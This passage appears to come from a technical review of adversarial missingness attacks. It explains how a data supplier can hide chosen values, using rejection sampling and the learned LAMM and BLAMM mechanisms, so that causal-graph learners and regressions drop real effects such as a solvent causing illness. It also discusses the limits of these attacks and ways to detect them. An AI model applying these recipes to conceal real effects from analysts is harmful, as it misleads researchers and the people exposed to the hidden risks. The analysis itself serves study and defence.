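Most tables have columns that play no part in the effect the adversary wants to erase. Koyuncu and colleagues also give a local version of the mechanism, which hides entries only in a chosen set of columns $V$. The remaining columns, $U$, stay visible in every row. The supplier calculates the density ratio $r(x_V)$ for $V$ alone. In each row, it shows all of $V$ with probability $r(x_V)/C$ and otherwise hides all of it.

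Among the complete rows, the values in $V$ follow the target. The values in $U$ come along with them, and they still depend on $V$ in the way they truly do. So the complete rows have the distribution

$$f_\alpha(x_V)\; p(x_U \mid x_V).$$

This matches the target only if $p(x_U \mid x_V) = f_\alpha(x_U \mid x_V)$, meaning that the other variables depend on $V$ in the same way under both models. Koyuncu and colleagues require this for the local version.

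The condition holds when every deleted arrow points into one variable $Y$, provided that $V$ contains $Y$ and all its true direct causes. Here is why. The nearest target changes only the factor for $Y$. All the other factors cancel from the density ratio, leaving

$$r(x) = \frac{p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}'_Y)}{p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}_Y)},$$

which involves only variables in $V$. We can therefore write the target as $f_\alpha(x) = p(x)\,r(x_V)$. Summing over the columns in $U$ gives $f_\alpha(x_V) = p(x_V)\,r(x_V)$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $f_\alpha(x_U \mid x_V) = p(x_U \mid x_V)$, as required.

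For an exposed worker who stayed healthy, this ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, the same as before. To delete arrows into several variables, an adversary would have to include each of those variables and its direct causes in $V$.

With $|V|$ of the $d$ columns open to hiding, the expected share of missing entries is

$$\frac{|V|}{d}\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

If the manufacturer's table has ten columns and $V$ contains the solvent and illness columns, 12% of the table's entries are missing. For the weaker effect of 55% against 45%, 2% are missing. But the two columns joined by the arrow have gaps in 60% of rows in the first case and 10% in the second.

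### When the ratio has no maximum

All this assumes that a finite $C$ exists. It can fail to exist in two ways.

Hiding data can't make the visible data match a target that includes a combination of values that never occurs in the true data. For example, suppose women always have a prostate-specific antigen level of zero. A target in which sex and antigen level are unrelated would include women with positive levels, which hiding data can't create. Omission therefore can't completely erase a relationship that rules out some combination of values, unless the target also drops one of the values involved.

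With continuous variables, every combination may be possible and yet the ratio may grow without limit. Normal (Gaussian) distributions are an important case. Let $\Sigma$ be the true covariance matrix and $\Sigma_\alpha$ the target's, and suppose that the two models have the same means, which we can set to zero. Then

$$\ln r(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\, x^\top\!\left(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1} - \Sigma^{-1}\right)x.$$

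This has a maximum exactly when $\Sigma - \Sigma_\alpha$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that every weighted sum of the variables has at least as much variance under the true distribution as under the target. The condition makes sense because the supplier can thin out the tails of a distribution but cannot make them fatter than a fixed multiple of the existing tails.

The nearest target breaks this rule. Suppose X and Y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The nearest model without the link makes them independent and keeps both variances at 1. The variance of X − Y is 0.8 in the true distribution but 2 in the target, so the target requires far more rows in which one variable is high and the other is low. The ratio of the target density to the true density is about 320 at X = 2 and Y = −2, and over 500,000 at X = 3 and Y = −3.

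Adding other variables does not help the adversary. When it deletes arrows into one variable, the nearest target keeps the variances of that variable and its causes, so the corresponding diagonal entries of $\Sigma - \Sigma_\alpha$ are zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row and column. For the difference to be positive semidefinite, the target would therefore have to keep all the covariances between these variables too, and the arrows would still be there.

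The ceiling of $1/C$ applies to any rule, not only rejection sampling, so no rule can show a positive share of complete rows that exactly follow this target. The early attacks were specific to Gaussian causal models, as Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) point out, and the exact mechanism is weakest in that setting. A finite ratio is easy to get with yes-or-no data, since it only requires every combination that the target uses to occur sometimes.

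#### What a supplier of Gaussian data can still do

The adversary can choose a target with smaller variances. If X and Y are independent with variance 0.4 each, X − Y has variance 0.8 under both models. The largest ratio is then 2, at the point where both variables are zero, so the supplier can show half the rows. The rule works out to showing a row with probability

$$\exp\!\big(-0.469\,(x+y)^2\big).$$

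The adversary keeps rows in which X and Y cancel out and drops most of those in which both are high or both are low. The visible correlation is then zero, but the standard deviation of each variable falls from 1 to 0.63, which anyone who knows the usual spread of the measurements is likely to notice. An auditor also has an easier job, because the expected log-likelihood gap between the truth and this target model is 0.81 per row, compared with 0.22 for the nearest independent model.

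The supplier can show at most half the rows in full if the target must have independent columns and the same means. A less ambitious target that keeps 80% of the variance in both columns still can't bring the correlation below 0.5. Weak correlations are again much easier to erase. If the true correlation is 0.1, lowering the variance to 0.9 is enough to make the columns independent, and the supplier can show 90% of the rows.

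A supplier can instead aim for the nearest target and accept some error. Block and Polyanskiy study a version of this problem, in which someone has a fixed number of draws from one distribution and must pick one that looks as if it came from another. They show that an exact match may be impossible without a bound on the ratio, but that a modified rejection sampler can produce an approximate match under weaker conditions by leaving out the part of the target where the ratio exceeds a cap. They also prove that no other way of choosing from the draws does much better in general.

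In a simple version, our supplier shows each row with probability equal to its ratio divided by the cap, and always shows the few rows whose ratio is above the cap. With a true correlation of 0.6, approximate calculations give the following results.

| Rule | Rows shown | Visible correlation | Visible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide rows at random | any share | 0.6 | 1 |
| Exact, target variance 0.4 | 50% | 0 | 0.4 |
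| Nearest target, ratio capped at 3 | 31% | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Nearest target, ratio capped at 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.92 |

The variances look more natural under the capped rules, but a weaker link remains. Whether the modeller then drops the arrow depends on the number of visible rows and how heavily the software penalises extra arrows.

In their experiment with rejection sampling, Koyuncu and colleagues set $C$ to the largest ratio in the sample, which is always finite and gives every row a valid probability. *An Easy Rejection Sampling Baseline via Gradient Refined Proposals* (2023) uses a related method from Caffo and colleagues, which starts by guessing that the largest ratio is 1 and adjusts the guess as draws come in. In that paper's tests, the estimate settled in under 100 iterations.

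But an estimate of the largest ratio can't settle if the true ratio has no maximum. For the nearest target at correlation 0.6, the largest ratio among 1,000 rows is typically about 20, so the supplier shows about one row in 20. Among 100,000 rows it is typically about 280, and the supplier shows fewer than one in 250. As the table grows, the visible rows come to resemble the target, but the share of rows with gaps approaches 100%. So an attack can succeed on a particular dataset, as some of theirs did, even though no fixed rule can make the visible rows match the target exactly for unlimited data.

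### Clues in the columns that stay visible

The local version has another difficulty, which also affects yes-or-no data. The theorem's condition applies to *every* mask that shows anything, but so far we have checked only the complete rows. In the other rows, the supplier has hidden all of $V$ but the modeller can still see $U$, so the condition applies to them too.

What do these rows look like? The supplier starts with the true distribution of $U$ and removes the complete rows, which follow the target. If the condition on preserved dependence holds, what remains is

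$$\frac{p(x_U) - f_\alpha(x_U)/C}{1 - 1/C}.$$

This equals the target's distribution $f_\alpha(x_U)$ only if $p(x_U) = f_\alpha(x_U)$. The two models must therefore give the always-visible columns the same distribution, which preserved dependence on $V$ doesn't guarantee. The printed proof of the local version in the 2023 paper appears to need this extra condition for the rows in which all of $V$ is missing. The general mechanism doesn't need it, because it blanks the whole row whenever it rejects one.

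We can see the gap in the proof by adding two columns to the manufacturer's table. Let W be whether a worker's locker contained solvent-stained gloves, and Z whether the worker took long-term sick leave. X alone causes W, Y alone causes Z, and each effect agrees with its cause 90% of the time. The manufacturer wants to delete the arrow from X to Y, so it applies the local version with $V$ = {X, Y}. W and Z depend on X and Y in the same way under both models, which satisfies the stated condition.

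The 400 complete rows fit the target, with X and Y unrelated and W and Z unrelated. But the 600 rows with gaps are all matching pairs, since the manufacturer never hides a mixed one, so X and Y are perfectly correlated in them. Each copy has a correlation of 0.8 with its cause, so the correlation between W and Z in these rows is 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.64, when it should be zero under the target.

This defeats the attack, at least in its full form. The true model's log-likelihood is still about 89 lower than the target's on the complete rows, but it is about 108 higher on the other 600, because gloves and sick leave are correlated under the true model and not under the target. Overall, the true model's log-likelihood is about 18 higher. Among models that treat yes and no symmetrically, one fits better than both, with a correlation of about 0.37 between X and Y and copies that agree with their causes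 about 93% of the time. The manufacturer has made the solvent look less harmful than it is but has not removed the arrow.

W or Z alone would not harm the attack, because in the rows with gaps each is yes half the time, as the target predicts. The attacker has a problem when the visible columns together carry information about both variables that the deleted arrow connected. This is common in real tables, where several columns often measure nearly the same thing. An analyst can also look for this leftover dependence directly.

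#### A repair for the adversary

The manufacturer can avoid the problem by using the same probabilities but hiding Y and Z in the 600 rejected rows, leaving X and W visible. The false model keeps the true joint distribution of X and W, so the visible entries in these rows now look like a sample from it, as do the complete rows. The false model is again a global maximum of the likelihood. The manufacturer still hides two of the four columns in 600 rows, or 30% of all entries.

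The same recipe works whenever the adversary deletes arrows into one variable and the density ratio has a maximum. In each rejected row, the adversary hides that variable and everything downstream of it. The other variables can stay visible because the nearest target leaves their distribution unchanged. This is why the adversary could hide only Y in the original attack, even though the decision to hide it depended on both X and Y.

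This repair doesn't work for Gaussian data. If X is visible in every row and always follows the target, the target must keep X's true variance. As we saw, it must then also keep X's covariance with Y for the ratio to be finite. The supplier would have to hide some values of X too, or settle for an approximate attack.

*Adversarial missingness attacks on causal structure learning* (2024) is a longer journal version of the 2023 paper. The summaries of the result in *Exploiting the Data Gap* and in the abstract of Koyuncu's doctoral thesis, *Variable selection and manipulation with missing data* (2024), are too brief to show whether the journal version adds the condition on the always-visible columns. Anyone relying on the local guarantee should check how the journal version states it.

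## Attacks on the learning of causal graphs

Exact rejection sampling can hide most of a finite table. With 1,000 Gaussian rows and a correlation of 0.6, it typically leaves only about 50 rows visible, too few to give the intended result reliably. Even if those rows follow the target distribution exactly, their sample correlation varies around zero with a standard error of about 0.14, so the modeller may find a link by chance.

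Rejection sampling also does more than the adversary needs. It reproduces the target's whole distribution, whereas a modeller who fits a normal distribution to complete rows uses only their means, variances and covariances. Suppose the supplier shows a row only when

$$(x-y)^2 > 0.57 + 0.1\,(x+y)^2.$$

By my calculation, this leaves about 31% of rows visible, with both variances still close to 1 and a correlation of about zero. The modeller therefore fits the nearest independent target, even though the visible rows don't follow it. The drawback is that the visible data look odd, because a scatter plot would have an empty band along the line where X equals Y, where the true data are densest.

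### Learning which values to hide

Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) automated the search for rules that hide less data. Their learned adversarial missingness mechanism, or LAMM, uses a small neural network that takes a row's true values and returns a probability for each mask the adversary is willing to use. If the adversary may hide values in only two columns, each row has four possible masks, whose probabilities add up to one.

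The adversary trains the network by simulating the modeller. Write $\phi$ for the network's weights, $\alpha$ for the target model's parameters and $\tilde\theta(\phi)$ for the parameters that the simulated modeller would fit. *Exploiting the Data Gap* describes the method as a problem on two levels:

$$\min_\phi\; \Delta\big(\tilde\theta(\phi), \alpha\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\phi), \qquad \tilde\theta(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \tilde f(\theta, \phi).$$

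In the inner problem, on the right, the modeller fits a model, and in the outer one the adversary chooses the missingness mechanism. $\Delta$ measures how far the fitted model is from the target, $\Omega$ grows with the amount of hidden data, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the adversary gives to hiding less. The attack is white-box, and the adversary has all the data the modeller will use.

We can see what the penalty does by returning to the solvent data. Let $h$ be the chance that the manufacturer hides Y in a matching pair, and suppose it always shows the mixed pairs. The share of matching pairs in the fitted model is then

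$$p(h) = \frac{0.8(1-h)}{1-0.8h}.$$

At $h = 0.75$ this is 0.5, so the link disappears, as before. Suppose the manufacturer instead minimises the KL divergence from the target plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the share of hidden entries, $0.4h$. With $\lambda$ at about 0.38, its best choice is $h = 0.7$, which hides 28% of entries instead of 30% and leaves a correlation of 0.09. With $\lambda = 1$, its best choice is to hide nothing.

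Any positive penalty makes this adversary stop short of the target, because hiding the last few values barely improves the fit. Whether the remaining link matters depends on how the modeller decides which arrows to keep.

### Weighted expectation-maximisation

Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would change the result. This is hard to work out when masks are drawn at random, because the fitted model changes in jumps. If the chance of hiding a cell rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a particular draw usually stays the same, but occasionally the whole cell disappears.

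Weighted expectation-maximisation avoids this by entering each row into the simulated fit once for every possible mask, weighted by that mask's probability, instead of drawing masks during training. In the solvent example, the 400 yes-yes records become $400(1-h)$ complete records and $400h$ records that show only X. These counts need not be whole numbers.

EM then proceeds as usual. If the current model gives matching pairs a total probability of $p$, one round replaces it with

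$$p' = 0.8(1-h) + 0.8h\,p.$$

The first term comes from the complete matching pairs, and the second from the rows with a gap, which the expectation step divides between matching and mixed pairs according to the current model. Both terms change smoothly with $h$, and so does the result of any number of rounds. The adversary can therefore use the chain rule to work backwards through the rounds and find which way to change $h$. At $h = 0.5$, for example, the fully converged correlation is 0.33, and hiding one more percentage point of the matching pairs lowers it by about 0.009.

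LAMM applies the same idea to a network with many weights. This takes much less work than a direct search, because a table with 1,000 rows and two columns that the adversary may hide has $2^{2000}$ possible patterns of missing entries but only 4,000 combinations of row and mask. The number of masks still doubles with each extra column the adversary may hide, so it helps to keep that set of columns small.

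After training, the adversary draws one real set of masks and sends the table to the modeller, so the result again depends on chance. If the manufacturer hides each matching pair's Y independently with probability 0.75, the fitted correlation in 1,000 records varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A fair test of any such attack therefore needs repeated draws.

The adversary also doesn't know where the modeller's EM will start. With $h = 0.7$ and software that stops after two rounds, the fitted correlation is 0.06 if EM starts from no link and 0.25 if it starts from the true correlation of 0.6. An adversary who simulated only the first start would overestimate its success, so the researchers train the mechanism on fits from several starting points at once.

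In this example more rounds would remove the difference because the likelihood has only one peak, but they may not when it has several. Choosing which true values to show can even create false local optima. *Exploiting the Data Gap* cites work in which an adversary did this by revealing extra true entries in matrix completion, the task of filling in a large table from some of its cells.

### The methods under attack

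The experiments used four ways to learn a graph, which differ in how they treat gaps.

- MissDAG, which Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MissDAG*, alternates between estimating the missing entries under the current model and searching for the acyclic graph with the best likelihood.
- PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with every pair of variables linked and removes a link when it finds other variables that make the pair independent.
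- MissPC adapts PC to incomplete data. Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data*, developed it because independence relations among the visible values can differ from those in the complete data, and it tries to correct for the difference.
- NOTEARS replaces the search over separate graphs with one smooth optimisation over arrow strengths, using a constraint that rules out cycles.

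PC and NOTEARS need a complete table, so the researchers filled the gaps with column means first.

MissDAG is the natural target for LAMM because it assumes that the missingness is ignorable and maximises a likelihood, which is the behaviour that LAMM simulates. Success against MissDAG shows that the attack works on the kind of learner it was designed for, and the other methods test whether it works on others.

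Mean imputation can introduce errors into a causal graph even without an adversary. Suppose a visible variable U causes both X and Y, has a correlation of 0.8 with each, and is their only connection. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.64, which vanishes when we hold U constant. If we blank X and Y together in a random 70% of rows and fill in the means, the correlation between them is unchanged, but each one's correlation with U falls to 0.44. Holding U constant now leaves a correlation of 0.55 between X and Y, so PC would keep a link that does not exist. An adversary can exploit such distortions more directly in ordinary regression. For graph learning, they mainly show that mean imputation is a poor baseline to attack.

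### Three variables

In the three-variable simulation described earlier, the data came from a linear Gaussian model and the adversary hid 27% of the entries. The attack always removed the arrow, whereas hiding the same number of entries at random never did.

This is the cleanest of the results because the random gaps removed as much data as the attack, so a shortage of data can't explain the missing arrow. With 50 successes in 50 draws from a given start, a failure rate above about 6% would be unlikely. That figure accounts only for random variation in the masks. The draws all concern one small model, so we can't infer from them how often the attack would succeed with a stronger arrow or a denser graph.

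### Six variables

The six-variable simulation was larger, with 50,000 rows. Hiding about 70% of the two columns joined by the arrow removed only 23% of the table's entries, a slightly smaller share than in the three-variable test, but left the modeller just 15,000 rows showing both variables.

LAMM succeeded against MissDAG, but so did hiding 70% of the values at random when MissDAG started from a diagonal matrix instead of the truth. The attack's successes from the diagonal start therefore don't show that the choice of which values to hide mattered. Its successes from the true start are much better evidence that it did.

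If random gaps are enough to lose the arrow, as in this baseline, the adversary doesn't need a neural network or a density ratio, or even to look at the data. It can blank a random 70% of the values in two columns and blame a faulty sensor. Those gaps are MCAR, so no test for a suspicious pattern can catch them. But the usual remedy, trying several starting points, should recover the arrow here, because with random gaps and this many rows the true model should have the higher likelihood.

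The attack had little success against MissPC. This is surprising at first, because MissPC has no general guarantee against this kind of missing data. Its corrections cover MAR data and some MNAR cases, but LAMM may hide a value because of the value itself. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (Ceriscioli, Shimizu and Gupta, 2026) excludes this case in its conditions for recovering a graph.

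A likelier explanation is that the two methods tolerate different amounts of leftover dependence. With 15,000 complete rows, a test at the 5% level can detect a correlation as small as about 0.016. NOTEARS and similar methods often delete any arrow whose estimated strength is below a fixed cut-off, commonly 0.3, however many rows there are. If an attack shrank a link only to 0.09 to limit the number of missing values, the link would fall below that cut-off, but the test would easily detect it. LAMM was also trained against a simulated likelihood fit, so its training gave it no incentive to remove dependence that the fit would miss.

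MissPC can also be fooled. In the manufacturer's 1,000 records, Y is missing for 300 of the 500 workers who handled the solvent and for 300 of the 500 who did not, so a search for causes of the gaps among the visible columns finds nothing to correct. X and Y are exactly independent in the complete rows, so a method based on independence tests would delete the arrow, just as MissDAG would. MissPC probably resisted the attack in the Gaussian experiment in large part because Gaussian links are hard to erase completely and the adversary was aiming at something else.

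Running both kinds of method is still worthwhile, because if the likelihood method drops an arrow that the independence tests keep, the modeller has a reason to investigate. I would treat agreement between them as much weaker evidence.

### The protein data

The third experiment used a dataset that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, with measurements of 11 signalling molecules in individual human immune cells. Biologists already know much about how these molecules affect each other, so the dataset is a standard test for causal learning. The attack on MissDAG had a success rate of 70% to 95% and hid 13.9% of the data.

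In the simulations, the researchers wrote the equations themselves, so both the target and the density ratio came from known parameters. With real cells, the adversary has to estimate a model from a few hundred rows, and the data may not be Gaussian or follow any acyclic graph. The attack still worked, with a rate of missing data that many modellers would accept without much thought.

To measure the effect of choosing which values to hide, it is reasonable to compare the attack with the same number of random gaps and subtract the rate at which each removes the same arrow. If the random rate were 5%, the choice of gaps would account for at least 65 percentage points. If it were 60%, the attack's lower success rate would be rather unimpressive, since a weak arrow near the cut-off can easily vanish from a graph learned from 853 rows. The comparison has to be made separately for each starting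 point, because an average in the six-variable experiment would have mixed a baseline of zero with one of 100%.

"Success" is also narrower on real data, where it means only that the method dropped the arrow the adversary had chosen. The rest of the graph may contain errors that predate the attack. A biologist who knows the pathway might notice the missing arrow at once, so the adversary's best opportunity is in a field where nobody knows the graph yet.

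### Beyond Gaussian models

The 2024 journal version extended the experiments to linear models with non-Gaussian noise and to non-linear models with Gaussian noise. The attacks also deceived popular learning methods in these settings. They still relied on the assumption that the modeller maximises the observed-data likelihood, a limitation that Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) set out to remove.

The adversary's simulation is harder outside the Gaussian case. The expectation step has an exact formula for a multivariate normal distribution but not for many other models. For those, Gao and colleagues use Monte Carlo EM, which approximates the step with random draws. An adversary who imitates a modeller using this method must also differentiate through the approximation, which adds noise to the training.

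On the other hand, exact omission can become easier. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y be 0.5X plus noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. The correlation is 0.2. If we delete the arrow and keep each variable's own distribution, the density ratio is at most $e - 1$, or about 1.72, so the supplier can match the nearest target exactly while showing 58% of the rows. With Gaussian noise, the ratio is again unbounded.

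Non-Gaussian models also let the adversary target the direction of an arrow. In a linear Gaussian model with two variables, both directions fit the data equally well, so a statistician can't tell which variable causes the other. Non-Gaussian noise usually makes the direction identifiable. An adversary might then prefer to reverse an arrow rather than delete it, so that the illness appears to cause workers' exposure to the solvent.

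The recipe for the nearest false model fails for two variables, because any distribution of two variables is Markov relative to both X → Y and Y → X. The nearest model with the reversed graph is therefore the true distribution itself, with a KL divergence of zero. The modeller can tell the directions apart only by also assuming that the noise is independent of the cause. To reverse the arrow, the adversary has to choose a target distribution that satisfies this assumption in the wrong direction. That target differs from the true distribution, so the adversary has to hide data to reach it.

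All the experimental results so far come from one research group. Koyuncu's thesis covers the same line of work, and *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) cites the 2023 attack, but no independent team seems to have repeated the experiments on causal graphs. The most useful replication would vary the strength of the arrow and compare every attack with random gaps, using the same rate, columns and starting points for both.

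## How row deletion and imputation expose regressions and treatment effects

A modeller who deletes incomplete rows or imputes the missing values, then runs an ordinary regression, is vulnerable to different attacks from one who maximises the observed-data likelihood.

Suppose the modeller picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of a loss $J(x;\theta)$ over the rows, such as the squared error in linear regression. With complete data and many rows, the estimate approaches the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss under the true distribution. Koyuncu and colleagues (2026) worked out what replaces that average when the data supplier chooses which values are missing.

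### Row deletion reweights the rows

Let $c(x)$ be the chance that a row with values $x$ reaches the modeller complete. After complete-case analysis, the average loss converges to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,J(x;\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big]}.$$

Each row counts in proportion to its chance of being complete. The manufacturer gave matching pairs a weight of 0.25 and mixed pairs a weight of 1, so a regression of illness on solvent finds no effect.

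Deleting rows with probabilities that depend only on the predictors does little harm if the regression has the right form. For example, removing half of the older exposed workers at random doesn't change the rate of illness among those who remain. To bias such a regression, the adversary has to make deletion depend on the outcome.

Gaps in a column unrelated to the research question can also hide an effect. Suppose the statistician also adjusts for age, which is unrelated to either solvent or illness in this workforce. The manufacturer leaves the solvent and illness columns complete but blanks the ages of 300 yes-yes workers and 300 no-no workers. Software that deletes incomplete rows by default then fits the model to the other 400, among whom the solvent appears harmless. These gaps depend only on values the statistician can see, so the data are MAR, and a likelihood fit would recover the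 true difference of 60 percentage points, as would a plain table of illness by solvent.

If the dataset has ten minor columns like age, the manufacturer could blank one at random in each of the 600 rows. Each column would then lack only about 6% of its values, but deleting incomplete rows would still remove 60% of all rows.

### Mean imputation fills gaps with a shifted mean

Mean imputation fills each gap with the average of the visible values, so an adversary who chooses which values to hide also influences the filled ones. In a large table, if a column follows a standard normal distribution and the adversary hides the top tenth, the visible mean is about −0.20. The hidden values average about 1.75, but the modeller replaces them all with about −0.20, slightly below the column's true mean of 0.

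With one predictor, mean imputation gives the same slope as row deletion. Each imputed value equals the observed mean, so it adds nothing to the predictor's variance or to its covariance with the outcome.

An adversary may need to hide very few values. Suppose the predictor and the outcome are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2. If the adversary standardises both, multiplies them in each row, and blanks the predictor in the 8% or so of rows with the largest products, the slope among the remaining rows is zero. Blanking a random 8% would leave the slope unchanged on average. In an illustration with two predictors, Koyuncu and colleagues hid one of them in 8.4% of samples and brought its logistic regression coefficient close to zero, with a p-value of 0.688.

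With several predictors, row deletion and mean imputation start to differ. Suppose the adversary wants the modeller to get the regression that leaves out column $t$. Let $e_i$ be row $i$'s residual under that target regression, its outcome minus its predicted outcome. In a linear or logistic regression fitted to the full table, these residuals sum to zero, and so do their products with each of the other predictors.

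If only column $t$ has gaps, mean imputation leaves all those sums as they were. The modeller's fit then lands on the target when just one more sum is zero:

$$\sum_{i\,:\,x_{it}\ \text{shown}} e_i\,(x_{it}-\mu_t) = 0,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean of the visible values in column $t$.

Row deletion makes the adversary's task harder because the fit uses only complete rows. Among those rows, the residuals must again sum to zero, and so must their products with each predictor, including $t$. With eight predictors, the adversary must meet nine conditions instead of one.

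An adversary who meets all nine conditions for row deletion also meets the condition for mean imputation, but the reverse does not follow. We should therefore expect attacks on row deletion to hide more values than attacks on mean imputation, and to work against mean imputation too. Attacks on mean imputation should transfer less well to row deletion.

### Regression imputation copies the distortion into the gaps

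Regression imputation fits its filling model, or filler, to the rows where the incomplete column is visible. Let $A$ be the table of always-visible columns, $b$ the true values of the column with gaps, and $W$ a diagonal matrix that holds each row's chance of showing that value. *Exploiting the Data Gap*, the first version of the 2026 paper, derives the coefficients that the adversary should expect the modeller's filler to have:

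$$\hat\beta = (A^\top W A)^{-1}A^\top W b.$$

Fitting the imputation model is a weighted least squares problem, so the model has the same weakness as any regression after row deletion. The modeller then uses it to fill in the values the adversary hid.

In the original solvent attack, half the workers in the 400 complete rows fell ill, whether or not they handled the solvent. Imputation based on those rows therefore fills all 600 gaps with 0.5. The estimated effect is wrongly zero, as it would be after row deletion. But the software now counts 1,000 workers and gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.04, less than half as wide as the −0.10 to 0.10 interval from deletion.

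An attack that meets every condition for defeating row deletion also defeats this method. When the residuals are multiplied by any one of the other predictors, the products sum to zero over the full table and over the complete rows, so they also sum to zero over the rows with gaps. The filled values are weighted sums of those predictors, so filling them in does not change the target coefficient.

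Many imputation models also use the outcome as a predictor, which usually reduces bias, but this doesn't help here for linear regression. In the complete rows, column $t$ has no link to the outcome once the other predictors are held constant, so the imputation model gives the outcome no weight.

### Searching for the mechanism on two levels

Koyuncu and colleagues built these limits into an attack called BLAMM, short for "bi-level formulation for learning adversarial missingness mechanisms". Like LAMM, the attack on causal graphs, it solves a two-level problem with a penalty for hiding values. As before, $\phi$ sets the hiding rule and $\tilde\theta$ is the simulated modeller's fit. The adversary can now aim for a particular treatment effect estimate as well as a target model.

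The main change is in $\tilde f$, the average loss that the simulated modeller minimises. It can represent any of the three treatments and any model with a smooth loss. The variables no longer have to follow a joint normal distribution. For mean imputation,

$$\tilde f(\theta,\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{m\neq 0} g_\phi(m\mid x_i)\;J\big(\hat x_i^{\,m};\theta\big).$$

The weights $g_\phi$ are the mask probabilities, as in LAMM, and $\hat x_i^{\,m}$ is the row with its missing values filled in. The fill value also depends on $\phi$, since changing the hiding rule changes the mean of the visible values.

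To improve the rule, the adversary needs to know how the fitted parameters respond to a small change in $\phi$. LAMM finds this by working backwards through the rounds of EM. BLAMM uses a shortcut called the implicit function theorem. At the simulated modeller's best fit, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is zero. If $\phi$ changes slightly, $\tilde\theta$ has to move by just enough to keep that gradient at zero, which gives

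$$\frac{d\tilde\theta}{d\phi} = -A_\theta^{-1}B.$$

$A_\theta$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and $B$ shows how the gradient changes with $\phi$.

We can check this on the solvent data. Let $h$ be the chance of hiding Y in a matching pair, and $p$ the share of matching pairs that the modeller fits after deleting rows. The gradient is zero when

$$\frac{0.8(1-h)}{p}=\frac{0.2}{1-p}.$$

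At $h=0.5$, this gives $p=2/3$, with $A_\theta=2.7$ and $B=1.2$. The derivative is −1.2/2.7, or about −0.44, so hiding one more percentage point of the matching pairs lowers the correlation by about 0.009. The earlier EM calculation gave the same figure, but this one needs only the final fit.

The adversary repeats this calculation and adjusts $\phi$ each time. It can compute the mask probabilities with a neural network, as LAMM does, or store separate probabilities for each row. Storing them works because the adversary has the whole table and doesn't need a rule for new rows. *Exploiting the Data Gap* reports that the longest training run in the regression experiments took less than 30 minutes on a desktop processor.

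### Making a real predictor look irrelevant

The researchers tested the attack on four public datasets. In each, they chose a highly significant predictor and tried to make its coefficient look like zero by hiding values only in that predictor's column.

| Dataset and outcome | Target predictor | Coefficient on full data | Hidden by attack on mean imputation | Hidden by attack on row deletion | Hidden by attack on regression imputation |
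|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing: house value | Median income | 0.45 | 18.1% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| Wine: high or low quality | Alcohol | 0.90 | 5.5% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| German credit: good or bad risk | Instalment rate | 0.32 | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Diabetes: disease progression | Sex | −23.1 | not tested | 12.5% | not tested |

The percentages are shares of the target column. The researchers didn't test the two imputation attacks on the diabetes data because its target, sex, is binary.

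They drew 20 sets of masks for each attack and compared them with the same number of random gaps in the same column. Whenever the attack matched the modeller's method of handling missing data, the target predictor became insignificant, with average p-values between 0.10 and 0.87. With random gaps, the predictor stayed significant, and the highest average p-value was 0.004, on the diabetes data. The amount of missing data alone therefore can't explain the attack's success.

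The attacks on mean imputation hid less than half as much data as the others in California housing and wine, and about half as much in German credit. This is consistent with their having to meet only one condition, while the others had to meet many. The attacks on regression imputation hid nearly the same share of the data as those on row deletion, perhaps partly because the researchers first trained them as row-deletion attacks.

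Abstracts of this work mention missingness below 20% and omit the California attack, which leaves 40% of the values in a key column missing. Few careful analysts would overlook a gap that large. The wine and credit attacks are more worrying because they leave gaps of 5% to 15%, which are common.

The attacks also change coefficients that the attacker isn't trying to hide. In the wine data, the attack on row deletion reduced the alcohol coefficient from 0.90 to 0.04, but it also moved the density coefficient from −76, with a p-value of 0.09, to −582, with an average p-value around $10^{-20}$. In the housing data, the attack on mean imputation changed the coefficient for average bedrooms from 0.78 to −1.42. Other predictors pick up the effect of the suppressed one, as they would if the modeller had left it out. The modeller may therefore report strong effects that are as misleading as the missing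 one.

### Attacks built for one treatment often work on another

In the attacks so far, the adversary knew how the modeller would handle missing values. The researchers also tested each attack on modellers who handled them differently than the adversary expected, including with MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations). MICE predicts each incomplete column from the others, adds random variation, and repeats the process several times. The table shows in which of the three main datasets the target became insignificant, meaning its average p-value was above 0.05.

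| Modeller's treatment | Attack built for mean imputation | Attack built for row deletion | Attack built for regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | all three | all three | all three |
| Row deletion | credit | all three | all three |
| Regression imputation | credit | wine, credit | all three |
| MICE | credit | credit | credit |

On the diabetes data, the attack on row deletion also succeeded against MICE.

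An adversary who doesn't know the modeller's plans should therefore design the attack for row deletion or regression imputation, even though this means hiding more values. The conditions above predict most of this pattern, although they describe an attack that reaches its target exactly. BLAMM is penalised for each hidden value, so it stops slightly short of its target. In a dataset the size of California housing, with over 16,000 training rows, even a small remaining coefficient can be statistically significant. This probably explains the one case where an attack designed for row deletion failed against regression imputation, with an average p-value of 0.0004.

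The attacks in this comparison hid different amounts of data. Against mean imputation on the housing data, the attack built for row deletion hid more than twice as much as the one built for mean imputation. Some of its success could come from the extra missing data, although the conditions show that the attack should transfer anyway. A fairer experiment would let every attack hide the same amount of data.

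#### How much protection did MICE give?

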